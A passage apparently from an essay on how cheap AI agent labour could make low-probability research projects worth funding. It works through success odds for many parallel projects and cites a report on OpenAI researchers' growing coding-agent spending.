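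Cheap labour could also make people more willing to try projects that will probably fail. A researcher has good reason to avoid a two-year project with a 2% chance of success. If agents could carry out such a project for $50,000, roughly what the linear-attention search would cost, fifty of them would cost $2.5 million. They would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success if their chances were independent. If they all depended on the same assumption, the chance could be as low as 2%, so it would be important to choose projects that rely on different assumptions.

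Companies can easily afford this. Patel reports that the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by coding agent use each went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August, or about $50,000 a week. Most of that use presumably goes into improving OpenAI's current models, where agents have recently become much more productive. As agents get better at that work, a company gives up more each time it assigns them to a neglected idea instead.
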